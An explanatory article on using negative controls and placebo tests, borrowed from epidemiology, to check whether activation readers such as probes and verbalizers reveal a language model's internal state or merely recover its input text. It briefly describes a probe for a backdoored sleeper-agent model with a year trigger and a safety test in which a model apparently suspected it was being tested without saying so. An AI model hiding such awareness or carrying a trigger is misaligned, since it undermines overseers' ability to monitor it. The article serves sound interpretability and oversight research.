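# Negative controls and placebo tests for tools that read a model's internal activations

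## What an activation reader does, and why a correct answer can mislead

An activation reader takes numbers from inside a language model, called the target model, and returns a claim about that model. Some readers return a single label, such as whether a statement is true. Others, which researchers call verbalizers, are themselves language models and answer questions in plain English.

Auditors want activation readers because a model's written output can omit information that its internals contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test of whether the company's model Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. A verbalizer's output showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it did. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security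 Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), and this raises the demand for readers.

However, a reader can give a correct answer that does not depend on the target model's state. Laboratory scientists and epidemiologists use negative controls to address a similar problem. They repeat a test under conditions where the effect they are looking for cannot occur, or they test an outcome that the effect cannot influence (a placebo test), and check whether the result still appears. Researchers have begun to do the same with activation readers. How the readers work determines what such a control must rule out.

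### Activations and layers

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

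$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $x$ is the input text, $h_0(x)$ stands for the initial vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two modules in layer $k$. An activation is the value of this total at one layer and one token position.

The first term of the sum is a code for the input word, and the activation keeps carrying that word unless later layers cancel it. Attention adds information about earlier words. The same vector can therefore hold both the text the model has processed and whatever it has computed from that text, and nothing in the numbers marks which is which.

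### How the readers work

The simplest reader is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from labeled texts, such as sentences marked true or false, and fits the formula $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $g$ is a function that turns the raw result into a prediction, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers to fit. The fitted probe predicts only the kind of label it was trained on.

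Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The researchers who built the probe took activations from short exchanges in which the answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" was either yes or no, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored new activations by how far they lay along this direction. The scores separated triggered prompts from normal ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt outscored a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Even a result this strong shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations, and the model may never use it.

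A probe needs labelled examples and a fixed set of classes. Two methods from 2024 need neither. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a text and saves the activation at one token. It then runs a model, usually the same one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, it replaces the vector at "x" with the saved activation, and the model continues from there. If the activation came from the last word of "United States", a successful reading continues the prompt with "New York City". Injection means putting a target model's activation into a reader's computation, by substitution or addition.

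The same method can show a model assembling a name layer by layer. With activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the output describes a country in the United Kingdom for the first two layers, a royal title for the fourth, and Diana herself for the sixth. The method scored significantly higher than trained linear probes on six of twelve tasks, including naming a company's chief executive (48% against 5%). The scoring was generous, because an answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of the layer to patch into. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information, so a correct output does not prove that all the information in it came from the activation.

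Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, follow much the same procedure with a prompt that asks the model to summarize a message, where the "message" is a row of five placeholders that all receive the activation. They noticed that the output tends to run on past what the activation contains. An activation for Mount Everest might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the last few words may reflect nothing more than how such sentences usually go on. They therefore give each output word a relevancy score:

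$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt, earlier words, activation}) - P(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt, earlier words})$$

A word that is just as likely without the activation scores zero. This is already a small negative control, built into the tool.

A model that hasn't been trained as a reader has never processed a prompt with activations from another computation inserted into it, which can make its output worse. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore train the reader on examples that each consist of activations, a question and an answer. To make an example, they give the target model a control prompt that asks for a manner or persona, such as talking like a pirate, add an ordinary user message, and save the activations. The question might be how the assistant will speak, and the answer follows from the control prompt. The reader starts as a copy of the target model. They insert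 activations from layer 15 of the target into layer 0 of the reader and fine-tune the reader to give the right answers. For part of the data, they leave out the activations at the control prompt itself, so that the reader cannot simply recover the instruction's words from them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widen the training so that one reader can take questions of almost any kind. The reader's prompt states which layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the reader's second layer, each activation $v_i$ joins the vector $h_i$ that is already at its placeholder:

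$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing by $\lVert v_i \rVert$ and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ rescales the activation to the length of the reader's vector. The reader therefore receives the activation's direction but not its size, which lets one reader handle vectors from different layers or even differences between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues added the activation to the reader's vector instead of overwriting that vector, because overwriting had made the activations grow too large during training.

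Their training set has about one million examples. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, and some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, made from seven classification datasets. In the rest, the reader receives activations from a stretch of text and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after it. This task needs no human labels, and adding it improved most results. It also trains the reader to recover input text from activations, which makes its later answers harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues add that the reader often guesses wrong because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty.

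Training of this kind requires questions whose answers researchers already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around the requirement with a pair of models, both built from the target. A verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. A reconstructor sees only the description and has to output the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector,

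$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the verbalizer's description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they now first fine-tune both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that leads up to each activation. After this step, the pair explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average activation and 100% means perfect reconstruction. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80%. The verbalizer therefore starts as a summarizer of input text. The reinforcement learning objective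 doesn't require its descriptions to be true, and some contain false statements about the input.

### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a user asks a target model for help with a letter and mentions in passing a hurling match and a sister in Cork. An auditor injects activations from the end of the message into a reader and asks what nationality the target model attributes to the user. The reader outputs "Irish". The user is Irish, so a benchmark would count the answer as correct.

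The auditor hopes that the target model inferred the user's nationality, that the activation encodes the inference, and that the reader decoded it.

But the activation may encode only separate facts, an interest in hurling and a relative in a certain city, which the target model never combined. The reader also knows about Ireland and can combine them itself. Its answer is then correct about the user but wrong about what the target model had concluded. Anthropic describes a similar case, also about an Irish user, in its own account of Activation Oracles, and contrasts them with linear probes, which are more likely to extract a meaning only where it is already present. Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model, which Barez and colleagues note usually makes them work better, but this also makes the problem harder to spot. A copy has nearly the same knowledge as the target, so its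 own conclusions will tend to agree with the target's even where it has decoded nothing.

The wording of a question can also give away the answer. If the auditor asks "Does the model take the user to be Irish?", a reader that outputs "yes" to most questions of this form will usually be right when the user is Irish. Open questions are only somewhat safer. A reader that answers "dollar" to every question about a country's currency will be right about the United States, Canada and Australia. A reader's prior is what it would answer from its own training and the wording of the question, without any activation. A prior scores well wherever the right answers are also the common ones.

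The reader may instead recover the words "hurling" and "Cork" from the activation and work out the answer from those, as a person reading the message could. This is text inversion, in which the reader recovers the input text from an activation and answers from that text alone, without using anything the target model computed from it.

These routes can also combine. One benchmark item pairs the United States with its currency. A reader can recover the country's name from the activation and add "dollar" from its own memory. It would do so even if the target model had the currency wrong.

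### Why the route matters to an auditor

An auditor already has the input text. If a reader works by text inversion, the auditor could have got the same answer without extracting any activations, by reading the text or giving it to any chatbot. If the reader draws the conclusion itself, the auditor gets a second model's opinion of the transcript, which may be useful but is not evidence about the first model.

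An activation reader would be worth the trouble if it conveyed privileged information, meaning information about the target model that is in its internals but cannot be learned from its input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, take the term from philosophy, where knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if others cannot observe that state directly. Their definition also excludes anything that prompting the target model would reveal. They found that a model given only the text matches verbalizers on commonly used benchmarks, so a high score on those benchmarks does not show whether a verbalizer conveys privileged information.

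A faithful reading can fall short of this standard too. Anyone who knows Ireland would guess from the letter the nationality of the user with a sister in Cork, so an auditor learns little more from a reader that correctly decodes the target model's inference. The interesting cases are those where the model's internal state differs from what the text suggests, as when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from a plain message or its makers have trained it to keep a word secret. A reader that depends on text inversion fails in exactly these cases, because it returns what the text suggests. It may still have an excellent record on cases where text and state agree, and an auditor who trusts that record will be wrongly reassured when the reader doesn't report a hidden state.

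A verbalizer can also raise false alarms. Many safety tests look contrived, so a capable verbalizer that recovers enough of the scenario may itself infer that the scenario is a test. It could then report that the target model suspects a test when the target's activations encode no such suspicion.

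## How negative controls exposed bias in influenza vaccine studies

Many studies of older people found about 50% fewer deaths from all causes among those who had received the influenza vaccine than among those who had not. But influenza accounts for less than 10% of deaths at that age, according to a 2015 systematic review, *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*. Even a vaccine that prevented every influenza death could not have cut total deaths by half, so the apparent effect came largely from another source.

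The studies were observational and did not assign the vaccine at random, so the people who chose to get it may have been healthier to begin with. A factor such as health that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare is called a confounder. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but medical records miss much of what makes an elderly person frail.

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested for this bias by including times of year when there was no influenza for the vaccine to prevent. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after influenza seasons. The relative risk is the risk in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the unvaccinated group, so 1 means no difference. The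 ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty due to the limited number of cases.

| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of pneumonia hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During influenza season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After influenza season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

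The vaccinated group's risk of death was 61% lower than the unvaccinated group's before the season, and the gap shrank from then on. If the vaccine had caused the gap, the gap should have been largest during the season. The figure of 0.56 is therefore not good evidence that the vaccine cut deaths during the season by 44%. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season.

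Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* (2011) reports the same problem in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where the gap between the groups appeared even before the vaccine was distributed, and standard adjustment widened it. This is probably because two biases were acting in opposite directions. Doctors urge the vaccine on people with chronic illnesses, which makes the vaccinated group look sicker, while people who are very frail or near death often go without it, which makes the vaccinated group look healthier. Diagnosis codes capture chronic illness better than frailty, so adjusting for them removes the first bias and leaves nothing to offset the second. In the 2015 review, nearly half of the studies still showed significant "protection"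 outside the influenza season after adjustment.

### The causal diagram

*Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology and made the influenza case a standard example. A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, makes the reasoning explicit.

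The diagram for the influenza case has four variables: general health, vaccination, death during the season and death before the season. Arrows run from general health to the other three, because frail people are less likely to get the vaccine and more likely to die in any month. The arrow under study runs from vaccination to death during the season. No arrow runs from vaccination to death before the season.

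Two things can be associated without either causing the other if they share a cause. In this diagram, vaccination and death before flu season can be associated only through general health. During the season, general health still affects deaths, but its influence is mixed with any real effect of the vaccine. Comparing deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the season therefore isolates the bias.

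Lipsitch and colleagues borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who leave out a treatment's key ingredient or check an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, recount. Epidemiologists have a version of each:

- A **negative control outcome** is an outcome that the exposure of interest cannot affect, such as death before the influenza season. For an activation reader, the counterpart is a placebo question.
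- A **negative control exposure** is an exposure that cannot affect the outcome of interest. For an activation reader, the counterpart is a substitute input.

Under Lipsitch and colleagues' definition, a negative control must involve no causal effect and must share its sources of bias with the variable it replaces. The last digit of a person's social security number cannot cause heart disease, but Schuemie notes in *Method Validity* that it would make a useless control. The digit is close to random, so it would show no association with heart disease however badly confounded the main comparison was. Death before influenza season is a much better control, because the frailty that raises the risk of dying in January also raises it in October.

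### A broken arm and multiple sclerosis

Zaadstra and colleagues (2008) used negative control exposures in a study of whether childhood infections contribute to multiple sclerosis, which compared the reported medical histories of people with and without the disease. People with a serious illness may search their memories harder for its causes, and so report more childhood infections even if they did not have more. The researchers therefore also asked about a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, which they thought could not plausibly cause multiple sclerosis. Two of the three were still statistically significantly associated with the disease, which suggested that patients recalled their medical histories more fully than people without it.

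Later research complicates this interpretation. *Concussion in adolescence and risk of multiple sclerosis* (Montgomery, Hiyoshi and colleagues, 2017) used Swedish hospital records, which do not depend on patients' memories, and matched each of 7,292 people with multiple sclerosis to ten people without it. The odds of the disease were 1.22 times as high after one concussion in adolescence and 2.33 times as high after more than one. Broken limbs, which the study used as its control, showed no notable association. If concussion does raise the risk, it was never a valid negative control. However, a 2024 study of Finnish records, *Pediatric traumatic brain injury and early age multiple sclerosis in Finland*, found no clear increase after childhood brain injuries compared with fractures, though its estimates were imprecise.

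A failed control also did not rule out every association in the questionnaire study. Zaadstra and colleagues reported a selective association between multiple sclerosis and infectious mononucleosis, which the Epstein-Barr virus usually causes. *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis* (2022) provides much stronger evidence linking the virus to the disease. Among people in military service, the risk of multiple sclerosis rose 32-fold after infection with the virus. It did not rise after infection with cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way and so served as a negative control exposure. The failed controls in the questionnaire study were a reason to distrust associations of about the same size as theirs, but a clearly larger one could still be real.

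### When the measurement or the sample is at fault

The influenza studies suffered from confounding, whereas the questionnaire in the multiple sclerosis study may have recorded patients' pasts more fully than other people's. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to this kind of error, called measurement bias, in which recorded values differ systematically from the true ones. Measurement bias is the closest parallel to a faulty activation reader, whose output may vary with something other than the state it is supposed to measure.

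One of their examples is a randomized trial of safe water storage and chlorination. Randomization prevents confounding, but caregivers reported the outcome, diarrhea in children, and those who had received the intervention might have under-reported illness to please the investigators. Reported diarrhea fell by 36%. The investigators had also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner drinking water could not plausibly prevent but which caregivers could just as easily under-report. Reports of these did not fall, which made the result for diarrhea more credible.

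The negative control in a study at a California beach instead left out contact with the water. Among swimmers who swallowed water, the odds of diarrhea rose by a factor of 1.74 for every tenfold increase in certain fecal bacteria in the sea. The study then matched the same bacteria measurements to beachgoers who stayed out of the water, and for them the factor was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.32). If people had reported more illness on days when the water looked dirty, for instance, the non-swimmers would probably have shown an association too.

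In India, researchers found an association between the quality of drinking water and diarrhea in children. They also found one between water quality and coughs, a negative control outcome because fecal contamination is unlikely to cause them. Arnold and colleagues suggest that caregivers may boil water once a child falls ill with anything, so a sample taken during the illness does not show what the child drank before it. The association with coughs revealed a problem that also applied to the diarrhea results.

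Selection bias arises when the way people enter a study distorts the comparison. In Haiti, investigators recruited cholera patients at treatment centers to measure how well a vaccine worked. Vaccinated people might have been more or less likely than others to go to a center, so they ran a parallel study of patients whose diarrhea tested negative for cholera. They estimated that the vaccine was 58% effective against cholera (interval 13% to 80%), and they found no association between vaccination and non-cholera diarrhea.

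These controls work only if the bias affects them in the same way as the main outcome. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, require a control outcome to share the unmeasured factors that determine whether the main outcome is detected. The timing of diagnosis matters too. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (2026) gives the example of acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination, for which fractures are a suitable control because both conditions are severe enough to send people to hospital, and an overcrowded hospital would delay both diagnoses.

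### What a failed or passed control implies

*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2022) explains when a control's result bears on the main comparison. A failed control shows that the control comparison is biased. This counts against the main comparison only if the absence of unmeasured confounding there would guarantee an unbiased control comparison. A passed control supports the main comparison only if an unbiased control comparison would also guarantee that the main comparison is free of unmeasured confounding.

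The control must share its biases with the main comparison to secure both implications, but this does not always work. A control that has an unknown real effect, as concussion may, fails even when the main comparison is sound. If that effect runs against the bias, the two can cancel, and the control passes when it should have failed. A control may also fail because of a bias that the main comparison does not have. Even when both share the bias, a failed control does not show which kind it is. Arnold and colleagues discuss a study of pneumonia patients in which certain antidepressants, used as the negative control exposure, were significantly associated with pneumonia. Selective referral to hospital could explain this, but so could ordinary confounding by age and other illnesses.

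A passed control is harder to interpret than a failed one. Arnold and colleagues point out that caregivers in the water trial may have understood that clean water prevents diarrhea but not ear infections. If they therefore under-reported only diarrhea, the control would have passed even though the main result was biased. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that two biases may cancel in the control comparison but not in the main one, as could happen with illness and frailty in the vaccine studies. A control may also pass because the sample is too small to reveal a bias, and a bias too small to detect in the control may correspond to a large one in the main comparison.

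Researchers can reduce this last worry by deciding in advance what they will count as a null result, as Bots and colleagues recommend, and by running a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. Without a positive control, a negative control may pass only because the method cannot detect anything. Good positive controls are scarce in medicine, so Schuemie describes how to make them artificially. For example, if a drug does not cause ingrown nails, researchers can double the number of cases recorded among people taking it by adding simulated ones. A sound method should then return a relative risk of about 2.

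### Using controls to calibrate and correct

Schuemie disagrees with Lipsitch and colleagues that a negative control's biases need to match those of the main comparison. He argues that real networks of causes are too complicated for anyone to know whether the two share the same confounders, and that a control that matched exactly while lacking the effect would rarely exist. He recommends instead using 50 to 100 negative controls, chosen only because they lack an effect and have some potential for bias, expecting that together they will cover the kinds of bias that matter.

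The spread of their results then replaces the usual assumption that a study without a real effect would be wrong only by chance. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the logarithm of the relative risk estimated for control $i$, and $\tau_i$ its standard error. The true value is zero, so any systematic departure from zero is a bias $\beta_i$:

$$\hat\theta_i \sim N(\beta_i, \tau_i^2), \qquad \beta_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

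Here $N$ stands for a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The controls supply estimates of the average bias $\mu$ and its spread $\sigma$. For a new result $\hat\theta$ that lies below $\mu$, the calibrated one-sided p-value is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\theta - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For example, suppose a drug study finds a relative risk of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. The ordinary one-sided p-value is about 0.0002. If the negative controls center on 0.80 with a spread of 0.15, the calibrated value is about 0.23, and the finding is unremarkable. The method assumes that the bias in the main comparison comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, so it offers no protection against a bias that affects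 the main comparison alone.

Other methods try to remove the bias from the estimate. The simplest treats the association in the control as a measure of the bias and subtracts it, or divides by it when the estimates are ratios. This requires the bias to be equally large in both comparisons. In Jackson and colleagues' data, dividing the relative risk of death during the season (0.56) by the relative risk before it (0.39) gives 1.44, as if the vaccine had raised mortality by 44%. Dividing by the relative risk after the season (0.74) gives 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The bias evidently changed over the year, so neither control period alone measures the bias during the season.

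*Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, a study of Kaiser Permanente members in California, found a modest benefit. Vaccinated members had fewer hospitalizations for pneumonia and influenza even before the season, but the association grew stronger when influenza arrived. From this change, the researchers estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of such hospitalizations among people aged 65 and over (interval 3.3% to 13.5%). They found no significant effect on hospitalizations for injuries, another negative control outcome. The vaccine could therefore have worked despite the bias that Jackson and colleagues exposed, though far less well than the early studies had suggested.

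A pair of controls can relax the assumption of equal bias. Suppose a hidden cause $U$, such as frailty, affects both the real outcome $Y$ and a negative control outcome $Z$, but not equally. A negative control exposure $W$ affects neither outcome, so among people with the same real exposure $X$, any association between $W$ and the outcomes must come through $U$. If a difference in $W$ goes with a change of 2 units in $Y$ and 1 unit in $Z$, then $U$ affects $Y$ twice as strongly as $Z$. The researcher can double the association between $X$ and $Z$ and subtract it from the association between $X$ and $Y$. In general, the method looks for a function $b$, called a confounding bridge, that satisfies

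$$E(Y \mid U, X = x) = E[\,b(Z, x) \mid U, X = x\,]$$

where $E$ now stands for an average. The function converts the control outcome into a quantity that responds to the hidden cause exactly as the real outcome does. For this to work, such a function must exist, both controls must be valid, and $W$ must carry enough information about $U$ to determine it.

*Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (2017) shows that, even with a well-chosen control, adjusting an estimate for a negative control exposure can give a wrong answer if either the control or the exposure being studied is recorded inaccurately. The paper therefore recommends leaving the estimate unadjusted and weighing the control's result alongside evidence from studies with different biases.

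## Applying negative controls to activation readers

A researcher who tests an activation reader chooses a question $q$ and a vector $v$ to inject, and the reader returns an answer:

$$Y = R(q, v)$$

$R$ is the reader, whose weights and prompt format stay fixed throughout. In epidemiological terms, the vector is the exposure and the answer is the outcome, so a control can replace either the vector or the question. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) also describes tests that change the population. For an activation reader, this means running the whole procedure on a target model that lacks the state, such as one never trained to keep a secret.

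### An experiment with a mixed exposure

In the vaccine studies, people's health influenced whether they got the vaccine. Here, the researcher decides which vector enters the reader, so that problem doesn't arise. If the answers change systematically when only the vector changes, the vector caused the change. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) uses the same reasoning to test whether an input to a computer system affects its output. A researcher can also run the same item with and without its vector, a comparison that is impossible for a single patient and a vaccine.

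Although the researcher assigns the vector, the target model computed its contents from a text that also produced the state of interest, so text and state remain confounded. A vector from the letter about hurling and Cork encodes those words, and it may also encode the conclusion that the user is Irish. Injecting the vector would then add both. A trial that compared a pill containing two drugs with no pill would have the same weakness, because it could show that the pill works but not which drug is responsible.

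To separate them, the researcher needs a substitute for the activation that meets the shared-bias condition. Ideally, it would carry the same text and affect the reader in the same ways, but lack the state. Medical researchers often don't examine whether this condition holds. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers. Researchers explained why they assumed shared biases in only 4.3% of those papers, and in 43.5% they did not specify which type of bias they meant to address.

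### Five substitute vectors

The table lists five substitutes in order of strictness. Its last column shows what, other than the state, could still explain a better score with the real vector.

| Substitute | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | The reader's prior, including hints in the question | Text inversion; a general effect of injecting anything |
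| Random vector of equal length | A general effect of injecting something of that size | Text inversion; damage to the reader from an unnatural vector |
| Average vector over many items | Features common to all the items, such as topic and format | Text inversion of whatever is specific to the item |
| Another item's vector | A general effect of injecting a real activation | Text inversion of whatever is specific to the item; misdirection by the other item |
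| Vector from the same text in a different state | Text inversion | Any other difference between the two runs |

Injecting a vector of zeros differs from injecting nothing. In a reader that replaces the placeholder's activation with the injected vector, zeros erase the original activation. The reader of Karvonen and colleagues divides each injected activation by its length before adding it, so a zero vector would mean dividing by zero. For a no-vector control, the researcher has to skip the injection and leave the placeholder unchanged. The same formula rescales every other substitute, so a random vector automatically has the right length.

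Several of these substitutes come from ablation studies, in which researchers replace part of a model's computation to learn what that part does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious replacement, is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends using an average activation or an activation from another input. Both keep the model closer to its usual range and delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs.

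The choice of items to average therefore matters. If every item comes from a contrived safety test, the average vector will still encode whatever makes the texts look contrived. A reader that outputs "this is a test" because of how the text looks may then do so equally often with the average vector and the real one, and the control would correctly show that the output is generic. But if the target model's activations really did encode suspicion of a test on every item, the average would encode it too, and the control would hide a correct reading.

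An average of many activations may also resemble none of them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an activation from another input as probably the most principled replacement, because it occurs naturally and the researcher can choose the inputs to hold possible confounders constant. For an activation reader, the substitute could come from a message of the same length on the same topic or, for the closest possible match, from the same text.

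*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from identical tokens that follow different contexts and checks whether the reader's answers differ. However, attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the reader might still recover words from those contexts. Another option is to run two versions of the target model on the same input. This avoids the problem, but the training that made the versions different may have changed more than the state of interest.

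### When a substitute damages the reader

Zero and random vectors can break the shared-bias condition by making the reader worse at answering anything. Zhang and Xin (2026) observed this in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, which tested whether one small language model could pass a step of reasoning to another through its activations. Without injection, the receiving model answered 8.8% of 396 questions correctly. The score stayed at 8.8% when they replaced its activations at one layer with identical copies, which confirmed that the injection procedure did no harm. Random vectors of the same length reduced the score to zero, and vectors of zeros reduced it to 0.3%.

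The model's own activations appear to contribute 8.8 percentage points when compared with random vectors but nothing when compared with no injection, so the whole difference is damage from the random vectors. The damage is probably smaller for a reader, since Zhang and Xin overwrote activations that the receiving model needed for its answer, while a reader's placeholder holds nothing essential. Adding a small vector instead of overwriting barely changed their model's score. Still, a researcher whose only control is a random vector cannot tell how much of the difference is damage.

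Zhang and Xin also ran a control that paired each question with another item's vector. Vectors translated from the sending model to suit the receiver scored 0.3% when they matched the question and 0.6% when they didn't. Zhang and Xin conclude from the low mismatched score that any remaining signal is specific to the question. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because this kind of control is informative only when the matched vectors work, and here they did no better than the mismatched ones.

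Another item's vector can also lower the score because the reader decodes it correctly. If the substitute comes from a French user's message, a good reader will answer "French", and the researcher will mark this wrong for the Irish user. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) reports a parallel in models that predict the results of clinical trials. It compared each model with a "blind" version that had no access to any field identifying the treatment. One model, trained on a trial registry, beat a simple average on ordinary measures of accuracy, yet it predicted better without the treatment fields. A large language model did use those fields, and its squared error was 20% lower than that of its blind version. Giving that language model an unrelated drug made its predictions worse than withholding the drug.

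Koyun also swapped the treatment and comparison groups, and the language model's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Damage alone would not reverse the sign so consistently. The same check works for a reader if the researcher records whether the answer changes to match the substitute vector, not just whether it becomes wrong. A damaged reader makes more errors, but there is no reason to expect those errors to be "French" in particular.

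### Placebo questions and the double difference

The right placebo question depends on the bias the researcher wants to measure. To measure damage, the researcher can ask for the capital of France, which a working reader should answer correctly whatever vector it receives. To measure text inversion, the researcher has to ask something about the text, such as whether the message mentions a sport. The question about France would not work here because recovering the message does not help to answer it.

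Let $\bar{S}(q, v)$ be the share of items that the reader answers correctly, $v'$ the substitute vector and $q_0$ the placebo question. The double difference is

$$D = \left[\bar{S}(q, v) - \bar{S}(q, v')\right] - \left[\bar{S}(q_0, v) - \bar{S}(q_0, v')\right]$$

In a made-up example, replacing the real vector with a random one lowers accuracy on the real question from 62% to 30%, and on the placebo question about the capital of France from 95% to 83%. The real contrast is 32 points and the placebo contrast is 12 points, so $D$ is 20 points. $D$ estimates how much the real vector helps after subtracting the damage the random vector does. That help may still come from text inversion, which the placebo question did not measure.

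As in epidemiology, the subtraction assumes that the bias is the same size in both comparisons, but damage that ruins performance on a hard question may barely affect performance on an easy one. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) handles the same problem by stating how much the two biases may differ. It tests whether a model does better on the published wording of a benchmark question than on fresh rewrites, which could be a sign that the model has trained on the benchmark. Because a rewrite may simply be harder, it subtracts the corresponding gap on unpublished control questions.

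Let $[L, U]$ be the confidence interval for the main contrast and $[L_0, U_0]$ the interval for the control contrast. If the biases in the two differ by at most $\rho$, the interval for the effect is

$$[\,L - U_0 - \rho,\; U - L_0 + \rho\,]$$

In the invented example, suppose the contrast of 32 points has an interval of 23 to 41, and the placebo contrast of 12 points has an interval of 6 to 18. With $\rho = 0$, the effect lies between 5 and 35 points. The lower end reaches zero at $\rho = 5$, so the conclusion that the vector helps holds only if the damage to the two questions differs by less than 5 points. The researcher can report that limit instead of asserting that the biases are equal.

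To show that the contrast differs between the real question and the placebo question, the researcher has to test $D$ itself. Researchers often check only that the contrast is statistically significant for the real question and not for the placebo question, but this can happen when the placebo contrast is nearly as large and less precisely estimated.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has 200 messages and knows what the target model concluded from each. The researcher asks an activation reader for that conclusion under three conditions.

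| Vector injected | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Real vector | 124 (62%) |
| No vector | 82 (41%) |
| Same text, different state | 114 (57%) |

The researcher chooses same-text vectors whose conclusions differ from the one behind the real vector, and marks every answer against the real vector's conclusion. A reader that decoded the state perfectly would therefore get almost every answer wrong when given the same-text vectors.

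Because each item appears in every condition, McNemar's test is suitable, and Li and colleagues use it to compare verbalizers with their baselines. It ignores items on which two conditions agree. Let $b$ be the number that only the real vector gets right, and $c$ the number that only the control gets right. The statistic is

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Against no vector, the discordant pairs are 60 and 18, which gives $42^2/78 = 22.6$. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. Against the same-text control they are 30 and 20, which gives $10^2/50 = 2.0$, with a p-value of about 0.16.

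The reader clearly uses the vector. It gives 42 more correct answers with the real vector than with no vector, but 32 of those also appear with a vector from the same text. The test therefore doesn't show that the reader uses anything in the model's state beyond the text.

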